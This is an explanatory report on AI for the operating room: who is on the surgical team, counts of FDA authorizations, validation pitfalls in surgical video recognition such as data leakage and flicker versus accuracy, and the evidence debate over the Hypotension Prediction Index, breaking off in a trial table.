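# Involving surgeons, nurses and patients in the design of AI for the operating room

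## AI in the operating room and the people it affects

Artificial intelligence (AI) in the operating room is software that interprets the video, vital signs, sounds and records of an operation to produce a label on a screen, a warning, a risk estimate or the movement of a robotic arm, for example. Most of it is decision support, which means it informs or advises a clinician, who still makes the decision. The problem it addresses is complications after surgery. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 300 million operations a year worldwide, with complications afterwards in one patient out of seven.

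Few of these systems have reached everyday surgery. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, blame regulation, cost, poor fit with the room's equipment and routines, doubtful usefulness and, above all, weak testing. A nurse or an engineer could have spotted some of those problems early, which is the argument for involving stakeholders. Stakeholders are everyone who uses a system, is affected by it or is responsible for it. The argument needs to be tested by measuring both adoption and clinical benefit. Adoption means sustained use in routine care, not just a purchase or a stated willingness to use the system. Clinical benefit means that patients do better, and a hospital can adopt a system without achieving it.

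### Who is in the room

Merck Manuals' *In the Operating Room* describes a basic team of a chief surgeon who directs the operation, one or more assistant surgeons, an anesthesiologist who controls the anesthetic and monitors the patient closely, a scrub nurse who passes instruments, and a circulating nurse who brings extra equipment. In some hospitals, a surgical technologist does the scrub nurse's job. Cedars-Sinai's *The Surgical Team for Children* adds that the technologist prepares the tools before surgery and counts them with the nurse. Assistant surgeons are often trainees. Biomedical engineers mostly work outside the room, where they keep the monitors, cameras and connections running. The patient is usually unconscious during the operation, so he or she has to raise any objection to a camera or an algorithm before the anesthetic is given.

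The sterile field is the important boundary for anyone designing a screen. It includes the patient's cleaned skin, the drapes around it and the surfaces where the instruments lie. Art of Anesthesia's *Everyone in the Operating Room, Explained* says that usually only the surgeon, an assistant and the scrub nurse work inside it, in sterile gowns and gloves, while anesthesia clinicians mostly stay out. A surgeon who wants to dismiss a warning on an ordinary touchscreen therefore has to ask someone else to do it, often the circulating nurse, whom the developer may never have thought of as a user.

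Technology has changed these jobs before. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review in *Frontiers in Science*, describes how surgery centered on the surgeon until the 1980s, partly because nobody else could see much. Cameras inside the body then let the whole team see the same image, and nurses and assistants took on more. The review forecasts that scrub nurses will supervise instrument-handling robots, circulating nurses will coordinate supply robots, and surgeons will spend more time supervising.

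The review forecasts how a nurse's job will change, but none of the nine departments listed as author affiliations is a nursing or anesthesia department. It is also inconsistent about who should see the software's output. At one point it proposes that AI give the rest of the team evidence they can use to speak up. Later it favors showing the options and probabilities to the surgeon, who chooses one, after which the others receive instructions. This keeps the chain of command and the liability clear, but it leaves the nurse without that evidence. Someone has to decide who sees the output of each product, and that isn't a technical question.

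### What the systems take in and put out

| Kind of system | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Video recognition | Video from a camera inside the body | Names of organs and instruments, the current step, safe and unsafe areas |
| Physiological prediction | Blood pressure, heart rate and other vital signs | A warning of trouble in the coming minutes |
| Whole-room recording | Room cameras, microphones, device data, vital signs | A synchronized record for studying errors, distractions and teamwork |
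| Risk scores | Age, diagnoses, test results, sometimes the surgeon's movements | An estimated chance of a complication or death |
| Robotic assistance | The surgeon's hand movements, scans, sensor readings | Movement of instruments, or limits on where they can go |

Robots are well established in hospitals, and surgeons control nearly everything they do. With the da Vinci system, the surgeon sits at a console and the robot's arms copy the surgeon's hand movements. Mako, used for knee and hip replacement, guides the surgeon according to a plan made from scans. The AquaBeam system has slightly more autonomy and removes prostate tissue within boundaries the surgeon has drawn. Fully autonomous surgery is still at the research stage. *Evolving surgical teams* cites a robot that operated without human intervention on pig gallbladders outside the body. Regulators are preparing for more autonomy.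 On September 24, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration's device log, *CDRH New* (2026), listed draft guidance on robotic surgery and a public workshop on robots with autonomous capabilities.

Video recognition is most advanced in uses where the results aren't needed during the operation. The product Touch Surgery labels a recording automatically and emails it to the surgeon five minutes after the case. Live use is at an earlier stage. Mascagni and colleagues report that several video models have run together on certified hardware, without malfunctions, in early clinical evaluations. Software that anticipates events has been tested only on old, curated recordings. Progress is slow partly because examples are scarce. According to *Evolving surgical teams*, many models are trained on only dozens of cases. Work in arm and hand surgery is at a similarly early stage. *The implementation of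 artificial intelligence in upper extremity surgery*, a systematic review, found twelve studies of AI for use during operations, most of them done in laboratories.

The Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of falling blood pressure, and the Operating Room Black Box, which records the whole room, are both commercial products. But the Black Box's best-known finding, a median of 20 errors per case, came from people analyzing the recordings by hand. Hospitals already use risk scores outside surgery. One of these, the Epic Sepsis Model, went into use after Epic tested it internally, and Reinke and colleagues note that it did much worse when outsiders tested it.

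### How many devices have US authorization

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI devices, with decisions up to June 29, 2026. The FDA had last updated the list on September 4. Of these authorizations, 1,230 are in radiology, 30 in anesthesiology and nine in general and plastic surgery, where Reinke and colleagues had found six in 2025.

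Nine is too low a count of surgical AI devices because the FDA files each device under the panel that led its review, which may not match where clinicians use it. For example, 21 of the 53 neurology entries since 2023 are surgical navigation or robotic guidance systems. Lee, Jay and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, found 70 devices with orthopedic uses by February 2025, some of them diagnostic, whereas the orthopedic panel has only eight entries in Alshahrani's later count. The FDA compiles the full list mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms, and it warns on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the list is not comprehensive. New versions of a product also appear as new entries, so the 1,614 entries represent about 1,195 distinct devices.

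About 96% of the entries went through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Six of the nine surgical entries instead took the routes for novel or high-risk devices. This is consistent with a field that has few earlier products for comparison, but nine cases are weak evidence. Lee and Youn (2026) point out in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* that authorization does not mean adoption, so these figures don't show whether anyone uses the devices.

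### From a clinical question to routine use

An algorithm that checks a safety step in gallbladder removal is a useful example because its early development is well documented. A surgeon operating through small cuts can injure the main bile duct by mistaking it for the small duct that leads to the gallbladder. Mascagni and colleagues cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries in which the main cause was a visual illusion in 97% of cases and poor technique in 3%. The standard precaution, called the critical view of safety, is to clear away tissue until exactly two structures can be seen entering the gallbladder, and only then cut. Guidelines recommend it, but video audits found that surgeons achieved it correctly in 9% to 16% of operations.

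The clinical question is whether software could notify a surgeon that the view is incomplete. Before anything is decided, surgeons can say whether they would want a live prompt or feedback afterwards, nurses can say what a prompt would interrupt, and patients can say what they would want to know about it. Any of them can also argue that better training would do more good than software.

The next step is to collect the data. Hospitals have to record and store the video, and ethics boards and patients have to agree to its use. At this stage, patients and staff can still decide which recordings leave the operating room and for what purpose, and engineers can explain what the equipment can capture. The choice of hospitals also matters, because existing collections come mostly from a few academic centers in rich countries, and kinds of patients who are missing now will be difficult to add later.

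Experts next label the images, marking the anatomy and whether each criterion is met. Engineers train the model on these labels, called the reference annotation, and score it against them. Experts disagree, so a project needs written rules and training for its labelers. Surgeons have their best chance to change what counts as correct at this stage. For this task, Mascagni's group built DeepCVS, which outlines the anatomy and then assesses each criterion. Its results came close to those of expert raters. This match between a model's output and the labels is called technical performance.

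Validation repeats the comparison on patients, and ideally hospitals, that played no part in the training. Reinke and colleagues drew on 92 experts to catalogue the ways validation goes wrong in surgical video. Clinicians can still say which errors are dangerous and insist that the developers report them. But if the model fails on badly inflamed gallbladders, the developers have to collect more data, because clinicians' objections alone won't fix it.

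The interface determines who sees the result, when, and on which screen. Nurses, surgeons, anesthesia clinicians and engineers can still move the display, silence it or have it removed. Even an accurate model can run into trouble if its developers don't talk to these people first. Reinke and colleagues describe how Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease did well on stored images but then had difficulty with the image conditions and patient flow of real clinics. The FDA is also interested in this step, and in July 2026 it held a town hall on its final guidance about the human factors information that companies submit. A company that substantially changes its product after authorization may have to go back to the regulator.

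A trial tests whether an AI tool benefits patients. A surgeon who has used the tool on one patient may operate differently on the next, so Mascagni and colleagues prefer trials that assign whole hospitals or surgeons, not individual patients, to use it. Patients can help choose which outcomes the trial measures if they are consulted before it starts. A trial is necessary even when earlier results are good. Software that spots polyps during bowel examinations had improved detection scores, but Reinke and colleagues point to a randomized trial in community practice where it lengthened the procedure without increasing the detection of adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer.

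The model is more or less fixed by the time of purchase, but managers, engineers and staff representatives can refuse it, limit it to certain rooms, or negotiate over training and who holds the data. In routine use, staff can ignore it, whatever the contract says. They may also use it in ways the developers never intended. Mascagni and colleagues note that in neighboring fields such use has sometimes failed to improve care or even made it worse.

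### Ways of consulting people

In an interview, a researcher asks one person open questions. Nurses may share worries that they would not voice in front of a surgeon, and explain the reasons behind them. But interviews don't show how common those worries are, or what nurses would actually do with the tool.

In a focus group, several people discuss the subject together, which reveals disagreements between professions. But participants may defer to rank, so if the senior surgeon speaks first, the group may seem to agree when it doesn't.

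Co-design involves future users while a product is still being developed and gives them a say in what it does and how it looks. It can reveal a bad idea before anyone has paid for it. However, the users who volunteer may be keener on technology than their colleagues, and their approval is not evidence that patients will benefit.

Usability testing means watching intended users try real tasks with the tool, often in a simulated operation. It shows where they hesitate, misread information or press the wrong control, including errors they would not report in an interview. It can't show whether they will still be using the tool a year later.

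A Delphi process sends a panel of experts repeated rounds of anonymous questionnaires to bring them toward consensus. Anonymity helps keep a senior surgeon from swaying the rest of the panel. In one case that Mascagni and colleagues describe, researchers found 101 variations in how 16 expert surgeons performed a rectal cancer operation, and four rounds produced agreement on 83 tasks. A Delphi process can't show that the consensus is correct, or what people outside the panel would have said.

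The best-known Delphi process in this field has the same limit, since medical and technical experts rated how much patients mattered to its goals. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2020), in *Surgical Data Science*, ran four rounds with these experts, who came from more than 50 institutions, to set goals for the field, and kept the goals that at least two thirds of the voters supported. The experts then drew up the list of stakeholders to rate. It groups nurses with surgeons and anesthesiologists under "surgical teams," and puts patients and their families under "public and private stakeholders," along with charities, the media and citizens in general.

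### Three terms for judging a system

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are followed by the predicted event. It is closer to what staff experience than the AUROC is, and it can be low even when the AUROC is high. Adverse events happen during roughly 2% of operations, according to Mascagni and colleagues. If a detector caught 90% of them and raised a false alarm in 10% of uneventful operations, then over 1,000 operations it would catch 18 of 20 events and raise 98 false alarms. About five out of six alarms would be false, for a positive predictive value of about 16%, although the AUROC would probably be 0.9 or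 higher.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a surgeon sees a green marker and stops looking at the duct. Ignoring a tool that is right also does harm. *Evolving surgical teams* cites evidence, not specific to surgery, that people working with AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were greatest in decision-making tasks, and most operating room AI is supposed to support decisions.

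## Surgical video recognition: when a high accuracy score misleads

Software that follows an operation on video usually labels one frame at a time. Engineers score it by its accuracy, the share of frames where its label matches an expert's. Reinke and colleagues argue that this frame-by-frame approach suits still images, such as X-rays, much better than surgical video. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, their order carries information, and the few seconds in which a surgeon cuts a duct matter more than the minutes spent tidying up afterwards.

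The catalogue of validation errors began with a survey and a workshop at a 2023 meeting of gastrointestinal surgeons. A core team drafted a list from the literature and the experience of three research groups, and used AI search tools to look for gaps. A 92-member panel then worked on the list over six Delphi rounds, and between 46% and 70% of members answered in each round. The final list has 18 errors, and agreement on it reached 98%.

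Six of the errors are about data. One, called data leakage, is putting frames from the same patient in both the training set and the test set, so the model can score well by memorizing patients. A model that outlines instruments had a Dice coefficient of 0.74 when the researchers split the frames this way, but 0.55 on unseen data. This coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the model's outline overlaps with the expert's (twice the shared area, divided by the sum of the two areas). Data leakage is also a concern for software that predicts low blood pressure.

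Seven errors are about the choice of metric. Two models that outline the gallbladder can both have a Dice coefficient of 0.82 even if one follows the edge closely and the other produces a misshapen blob. A surgeon removing the gallbladder needs to know where the edge is, so a metric based on distance from the true edge would be better.

The other five are about how researchers combine and report scores. For example, in recordings of bowel surgery, the average Dice coefficient over all frames hid much lower scores in the two most important and complex phases of the operation.

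### Why a surgeon may prefer the lower score

Accuracy is a poor measure of flicker, meaning a label that keeps jumping back and forth. Suppose an operation lasts 100 frames and changes phase once, after frame 50. Model A mislabels every tenth frame as the other phase, so its accuracy is 90%, but its label changes 18 times. Eight of its ten errors add two changes each, one to the wrong label and one back. The errors on frames 50 and 100 add only one each, because the true phase changes right after frame 50 and the recording ends at frame 100. Model B's only mistake is to switch phase 12 frames late. Its accuracy is lower, at 88%, but its label changes only once.

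An engineer looking only at accuracy would choose Model A, but a surgeon who glances at a screen during the operation may well prefer Model B. With A, the surgeon would have to look again to tell a real change of phase from another flicker, and a checklist set to open at the start of the second phase would open nine times. B is wrong for one stretch, which lasts 12 seconds at the common research rate of one frame per second, and then stays right.

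The preference depends on the use, though. If a manager wants to know afterwards how long each phase took, Model A's errors cancel out and it gives the correct 50 frames for each phase, while Model B gives 62 and 38. If the second phase is dangerous from its first moment, a warning that comes 12 seconds late may be useless.

Several metrics measure steadiness. One is the Edit score, which *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows* (2026) reports alongside frame accuracy. The score compares the order of the labels and ignores how long each one lasts. If *e* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the model's sequence into the expert's, and *n* is the length of the longer sequence, the score is 100 × (1 − *e*/*n*). In the example, the expert's sequence has two entries. Model A's has 19, 17 of which must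 be deleted, so it scores about 11. Model B scores 100. But B would also score 100 if it switched 49 frames late, so the Edit score can't replace a measure of delay.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Temporal Inference Dynamics for Online Surgical Phase Recognition*, found a similar contrast in real models. They added a rule to the SKiT model for when its label may change. For each alternative phase, the rule adds up the evidence for it over the current phase, frame by frame, and never lets the total fall below zero. The label changes only when the total, adjusted for how much the evidence varies, passes a threshold. On 40 test videos of gallbladder removal, accuracy rose only from 91.9% to 92.2%, while the Edit score rose from 19 to 62. Average recall, the share of each phase's frames that the model labels correctly, fell from 86.7% to 85.5%. Liu and colleagues warn that if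 the threshold is too high, the model can recognize real phase changes late or miss them. They also give an example in which a model that never leaves the first of three phases gets the same Edit score as one that jumps between all three, and they propose another metric to distinguish the two.

When timing is critical, it needs to be measured separately. *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (2026) covers the moment when a surgeon pushes a port through the abdominal wall while watching through a camera. It measures flicker as the number of label changes per minute, and separately counts how often the model labeled the abdomen's inner lining too early or missed it.

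### How common the errors are

Reinke and colleagues reviewed papers from MICCAI, the leading conference on medical imaging and computer-assisted surgery, to find out whether researchers make these errors in practice. Of the 730 papers from 2023, 51 dealt with surgical data, and 46 of those used deep learning. Two people read each paper, and a senior reader settled disagreements. One reader later checked 89 papers from the 2025 conference against a shorter list.

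| | 2023 (46 papers) | 2025 (89 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of test videos | 22 | 10 |
| Clearly reported an untouched test set | 47% | 22% |
| Assessed nothing specific to change over time | 77% | 72% |
| Used a metric of behavior over time | 1 paper | 7 papers |
| Left it unclear whether the metric reflected clinical needs | 80% | 75% |
| Reported confidence intervals | 1 paper | 1 paper |
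| Did not report how much the experts disagreed | 98% | 95% |

Accuracy was the most common metric in 2023. About 31% of the papers gave a reason for their choice of metric, and two thirds of those cited the metric's popularity. The readers found no paper that took clinical importance into account when averaging its scores.

These figures reflect what teams reported as much as what they did. A team may have kept its test set untouched without mentioning it, and the drop from 47% to 22% may be partly due to the change of readers. Conference papers also tend to present new methods, few of which are close to hospital use. But the wider literature has similar weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding*, a systematic review of 188 studies, found that 71% relied on small datasets from a single center, 10% used external datasets for validation, and 6% addressed the move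 into clinical use.

Scores from two papers may not be comparable even when both report the same metric. *MoSFormer* (2025), which presents a model for recognizing surgical phases, notes that the published scores of a rival model, Surgformer, were higher because they were calculated differently, and it adjusts them before comparing the models.

### How uncertainty and rankings changed

Reinke and colleagues then reanalyzed existing results to see how much these choices matter. They mainly used results from a 2019 competition in which teams wrote software to outline instruments in bowel surgery. The test data they used contained 2,231 frames from only ten operations.

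The researchers first examined how uncertain the scores were. A score would differ somewhat with another sample of patients, and a 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for it. One way to calculate the interval, called the bootstrap, is to draw test frames at random, with repeats allowed, recalculate the score, and do this 1,000 times. That treats all 2,231 frames as independent. When the researchers instead drew whole operations first and then frames within them, the intervals for the Dice coefficient became 2.3 times as wide. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, the 2,231 frames carried only as much information as about 420 independent ones. For a model that names the instrument, action and tissue in gallbladder surgery, the interval for the main metric became 13.3 times as wide. A hospital that compared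 two products using the narrow intervals could easily mistake a chance difference for a real one.

The rankings also changed. The competition had pooled the frames from all operations and ranked ten algorithms by their fifth-percentile scores, which are close to their worst. When the researchers combined the same scores in five other ways, for example by operation or by phase, the original winner lost first place in four of them. The typical correlation with the original ranking was 0.68 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no association, so roughly one pair of algorithms in six had swapped places. No algorithm moved more than three places, and many of the scores were close to begin with. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the wrong team won, and ten operations may be too few to identify a winner.

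Breaking the results down by what each frame showed revealed that algorithms struggled when instruments crossed. Seven algorithms had to outline each instrument separately, and their median Dice coefficient fell by 0.34 in these frames, with a drop of 0.52 for one algorithm. Only 12% of the frames showed crossed instruments, so the overall score barely reflected the problem. Smoke and motion blur caused smaller drops.

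Another experiment, in a 2026 revision of the paper, tested whether general-purpose AI models could identify when an event happened in a recording, to within five seconds. On clips of up to five minutes, the best of three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus, which newer versions have since replaced) scored 43%. GPT-5.5 scored 21% without the video, so some of the answers could be guessed from the question. On whole operations the best score was 28%, based on only 32 questions. A surgeon searching a recording for a bleed could accept a six-second error, but the five-second limit treats it the same as a ten-minute error, so the researchers also reported the size of the errors.

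### Errors that take clinical knowledge to find

An engineer can find leakage or flicker without knowing any surgery, but finding other errors requires knowing what is happening to the patient. Suppose the phase in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct takes up 5% of the frames. A model that is right 95% of the time elsewhere, but only 40% of the time in that phase, has an overall accuracy of about 92%. Only someone who knows that this is the dangerous phase would think to score it separately, and someone also has to decide how much it should count. For one of the alternative rankings, clinicians weighted each phase from 1 to 3 according to its importance and complexity.

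Reinke and colleagues describe a bleeding detector whose training videos show a suction device only when there is bleeding. The model learns to recognize the device, so it fails when the surgeon uses suction for another reason or when blood appears without suction. A scrub nurse who passes the suction device in every operation could probably have predicted this failure from a description of the training data.

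Clinical knowledge can also show that a score is too harsh. A doctor looking for polyps often needs only a rough location, so the strict overlap thresholds common in general computer vision can count useful detections as errors. Experts also disagree about when one phase ends and the next begins, so part of Model B's delay might fall within the range of expert opinion. They might similarly disagree about where it is safe to dissect, and engineers used expert labels of those areas to train a model called GoNoGoNet.

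It therefore matters whose knowledge went into the catalogue. Reinke and colleagues call their process "multi-stakeholder," and the panel included surgeons, computer scientists, biostatisticians and people from regulatory affairs. But 75% of the panel had technical expertise, while 30% had clinical expertise; 5% had both. About 12% of the panel came from industry, and 70% had affiliations in Europe.

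The paper mentions no nurses or patients on the panel. One author is affiliated with a nursing college, but that doesn't show that a nurse took part. The panel's 124 recommendations include involving clinicians early in deciding what to measure, but they give patients no such role. Leaving patients out hardly matters for leakage, which is a mistake no matter who reviews it. It matters more for judging which errors are worst, since a patient might weigh a longer operation against a missed injury differently from a surgeon.

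### What a better metric can't fix

The paper compares surgery with four cases from other parts of medicine that went wrong for different reasons. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that advised on cancer treatment, had been validated on narrow, curated cases from a single institution. Better validation can catch that kind of fault, and the problems with Epic's sepsis model, before hospitals buy a product. Google's eye disease system had trouble in working clinics that no score on stored images would have revealed. Polyp detectors improved detection scores, but in the community trial they added irrelevant findings and did not find more adenomas.

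A model can also be accurate without being useful. Surgeons already know which phase of the operation they are in, so even a perfect phase label gives them no new information. It may be more useful to the people preparing for the next patient, and Mascagni and colleagues suggest that predictions of the time remaining could help with scheduling. They consider design at least as important as AI performance, because a surgeon is already handling instruments, recalling details about the patient and coordinating with colleagues. A metric can measure whether a warning was correct and on time, but not whether anyone was looking at the screen where it appeared.

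Harm is also harder to trace in surgery than in diagnosis. A diagnostic model typically gives one answer, such as whether a lesion is present, and someone can check it later. A model that advises during an operation gives a stream of answers, and the surgeon may follow some and ignore others. Reinke and colleagues point out that it is difficult to link a complication to the model's output at a particular moment.

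Trials therefore have to test whether patients do better, and Mascagni and colleagues argue that designs taken from drug research won't always fit. They prefer to randomize whole hospitals or surgeons. This guards against what a surgeon learns from the software carrying over to patients treated without it, which could hide a real benefit. In one such design, the stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the software and the hospitals switch to it one after another, in random order. Researchers can then compare each hospital with its own earlier results and with hospitals still waiting, but they have to allow for anything else that improved over the same months.

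A trial that randomizes surgeons needs more patients than one that randomizes individual patients, because one surgeon's patients tend to have similar outcomes. Correlated video frames require wider confidence intervals for the same reason. If each surgeon contributes *m* patients and the correlation between outcomes of the same surgeon's patients is *ρ*, the number of patients needed is multiplied by about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 50 patients per surgeon and a correlation of 0.02, the number nearly doubles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adverse events from 2% of operations to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group if it randomizes patients and about 4,600 if it randomizes surgeons.

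Few developers of surgical software can recruit that many patients. A smaller trial could measure how often surgeons achieve the critical view of safety before they cut, since most of them now fail to. A rise would be good evidence that the software changes what surgeons do, but it would not show whether fewer patients suffer bile duct injuries.

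## The Hypotension Prediction Index: accurate warnings and uncertain benefit

The Hypotension Prediction Index, sold by Edwards Lifesciences, warns anesthesia clinicians that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall too low (hypotension). Unlike most surgical video software, it has been tested in several randomized trials. In most of them, patients spent less time with low blood pressure. But in the first trial large enough to look for a benefit to patients, with 917 participants, the index did not reduce complications. Researchers also disagree about whether it adds anything to the blood pressure reading already on the monitor.

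### From waveform to treatment

Each heartbeat sends a wave of pressure through the arteries. A catheter in an artery or a cuff on a finger records the shape of this wave, and the software analyzes 23 features of it, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology*. It combines them into a number from 0 to 100, which it updates every 20 seconds. A higher number means a higher risk of hypotension. At 85 the monitor sounds an alarm, and if the number stays there for 40 seconds, a window pops up suggesting treatment.

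The index predicts hypotension, defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least one minute. Mean arterial pressure is the average over a whole heartbeat, and it pushes blood into most organs. A common estimate is the lower number of an ordinary blood pressure reading plus a third of the gap between the two numbers, so a reading of 95/50 gives a mean of about 65.

The figure of 65 is a convention. In *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management*, Saugel, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) report that kidney injury, heart injury and death are more common when the mean pressure falls below a level between 60 and 70. The risk grows as the pressure falls further and stays low for longer. They recommend keeping at-risk patients at 60 or above, but acknowledge that the harmful level probably differs between patients.

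After an alarm, the clinician checks a second screen to work out why the pressure is likely to fall. If the amount of blood pumped per beat varies a lot as the patient breathes, the patient may need fluid. Other measurements indicate whether the heart is contracting weakly or the blood vessels have relaxed. The clinician can then wait and watch, or give fluid, a drug to strengthen the heartbeat, or a vasopressor to tighten the vessels.

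### The dispute over accuracy

A meta-analysis of validation studies found that the index predicted hypotension 5 to 15 minutes ahead with a pooled AUROC of 0.89. Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025), in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, cite this figure but argue that the index's performance looks better than it is. The developers had selected the model's training data based on whether hypotension followed, which Michard and colleagues call data leakage.

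Suppose, for example, that every stable patient in the training data has a current pressure of about 90, and every patient who is about to become hypotensive has one of about 70. A model can distinguish the two groups by current pressure alone, so it doesn't have to learn subtler warning signs from the waveform. It will do well on test data selected in the same way, but it won't help much with a patient at 72 who may or may not get worse, the kind of patient for whom a clinician would most want a prediction.

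The index closely follows the current pressure. In a study of 100 patients led by Mulder, the rank correlation between the two was 0.99, so ranking the moments of an operation by the index gives almost the same order as ranking them by how low the pressure is. The AUROC depends only on that order, so the two should predict hypotension about equally well, and several studies have found that they do. The index passes 85 when the mean pressure falls to between 71 and 73, so Michard and colleagues suggest setting an ordinary pressure alarm at around 72. The alarm would also be cheaper, since adding the index nearly doubled the price of the pressure sensors.

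Davies, Sessler, Jian and colleagues responded to the criticism of the developers' methods in a 2024 paper in *Anesthesiology*. Jian had helped to create the algorithm. The paper compared validation that works backward from hypotensive events with validation that follows patients forward. This comparison can test whether the original scores were inflated, but a good result would not show that the index is better than a pressure alarm.

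Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) offer a better defense in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*. They analyzed recordings from 91 patients whose clinicians had not seen the index, and compared its alarms with simple pressure alarms. An alarm counted as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began.

| Alarm | Average warning | Alarms followed by hypotension | Hypotensive events missed |
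|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 for 40 seconds (pop-up) | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| Mean pressure below 70 | 1.8 minutes | 32% | 1.4% |
| Mean pressure below 72 | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| Mean pressure below 75 | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

The pop-up was right much more often than any of the pressure alarms, and Rellum and colleagues conclude that clinicians may prefer it for that reason. But the difference disappeared when they made the pressure alarms wait 40 seconds too, so the advantage seems to come from the delay rather than the analysis of the waveform. Liu and colleagues' rule for steadying surgical phase labels uses a similar delay.

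The delayed pressure alarm is still only a theoretical alternative, and Rellum and colleagues want prospective trials before anyone treats it as equivalent. They also tested another simple substitute, which extends a straight line through two earlier readings, so that a pressure of 80 ten minutes ago and 75 five minutes ago would predict 70 now. With readings five minutes apart, this method missed 96% of hypotensive events.

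Researchers have planned trials comparing the index with a blood pressure alarm, the comparison that matters most to a hospital. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (2026) is the protocol for a blinded Dutch trial to test whether the alarm is no worse than the index. FindATrial's *Comparing two methods to prevent low blood pressure during surgery* lists a planned Taiwanese trial comparing the index with an alarm set at 73 mmHg in 100 patients.

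### How a good predictor produces false alarms

Suppose the index has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it sounds an alarm before 80% of hypotensive events, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it sounds no alarm in 80% of the periods not followed by hypotension. Suppose also that many operations are divided into 1,000 time windows, and hypotension follows 100 of them.

| | Hypotension follows | No hypotension follows | Total |
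|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| No alarm | 20 | 720 | 740 |

Of the 260 alarms, 80 are correct, a positive predictive value of 31%. False alarms outnumber true ones because windows without hypotension are nine times as common as windows with it. If hypotension followed 300 of the windows instead, the same index would give 240 true alarms and 140 false ones, a positive predictive value of 63%. Clinicians may therefore find the alarm more annoying, and trust it less, in kinds of surgery where hypotension is rarer.

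Treating patients after an alarm can make the index's positive predictive value appear lower than it is. If clinicians respond to the 80 correct alarms and prevent half of the hypotensive events, 40 useful alarms will look false and the positive predictive value will appear to be 15%. Michard and colleagues make this point about the published figures, which range from 13% in an early independent study to about 30% in two larger ones. A study that avoided the problem by hiding the index from clinicians found 62%. Michard and colleagues estimate that between one third and two thirds of alarms are false.

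These figures also show that the number on the screen is easy to misread. Hypotension follows a value of 85 much less than 85% of the time, although *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* (Lai, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes that value as an 85% likelihood of hypotension within 15 minutes.

A false alarm can lead a clinician to treat a patient whose pressure would have stayed normal. Szrama, Gezela and colleagues (2025), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, looked back at 100 operations on the aorta, half of them monitored with the index. Time-weighted hypotension, the main measure, did not differ significantly between the groups. But patients monitored with the index spent 38% of the time with a mean pressure above 90, compared with 25% for the others. This difference is consistent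 with overtreatment, but the study can't prove that the index caused it, because clinicians chose which monitor to use and more of the patients in the index group had heart disease.

### What happened in the trials

Results on hypotension vary widely. Maheshwari and colleagues randomized 214 patients having noncardiac surgery and found no reduction in hypotension with the index. They suggested that an earlier alarm and a simpler treatment plan that emphasized prompt action might work better.

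Lai and colleagues told their clinicians to act within two minutes of an alarm. In 60 patients having long operations, the median time with blood pressure below 65 mmHg was 3 minutes with the index and 59 minutes without it. Clinicians in both groups responded equally quickly, typically beginning treatment 43 seconds after an alarm in the index group and 41 seconds after the pressure fell below 65 mmHg in the control group. The index group started earlier because the protocol made the control group wait until the patient was already hypotensive. An ordinary alarm at 72 mmHg might have prompted treatment about as early, but the trial didn't test one.

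*Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, published in December 2025, reports a similar contrast in head and neck surgery. Patients treated with the index had a median of 7 minutes of hypotension, compared with 46 minutes under usual care.

*Year in Review 2025* (Yao, Asseff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a pilot trial by Habicher and colleagues of 150 patients having lung surgery. The index's alarm threshold was only 70. Clinicians first gave fluid if the measurements suggested it would help, then a drug to strengthen the heart if its output was low, and a vasopressor if the output was adequate but the mean pressure was still 65 or lower. Patients in the index group had fewer and shorter periods of hypotension, but 5 of 75 had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 in the other group. Eight cases were too few to detect a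 moderate benefit or harm.

Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, tested whether using the index benefits patients. The trial ran at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, all of which had used the index before. In the index group, clinicians were supposed to give fluid or drugs, depending on the likely cause, when the index passed 80. The other patients received their hospital's usual care, which for nearly half of them included advanced monitoring of the heart's output.

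| Trial | Patients | Alarm and response | Time below 65 mmHg | Kidney injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
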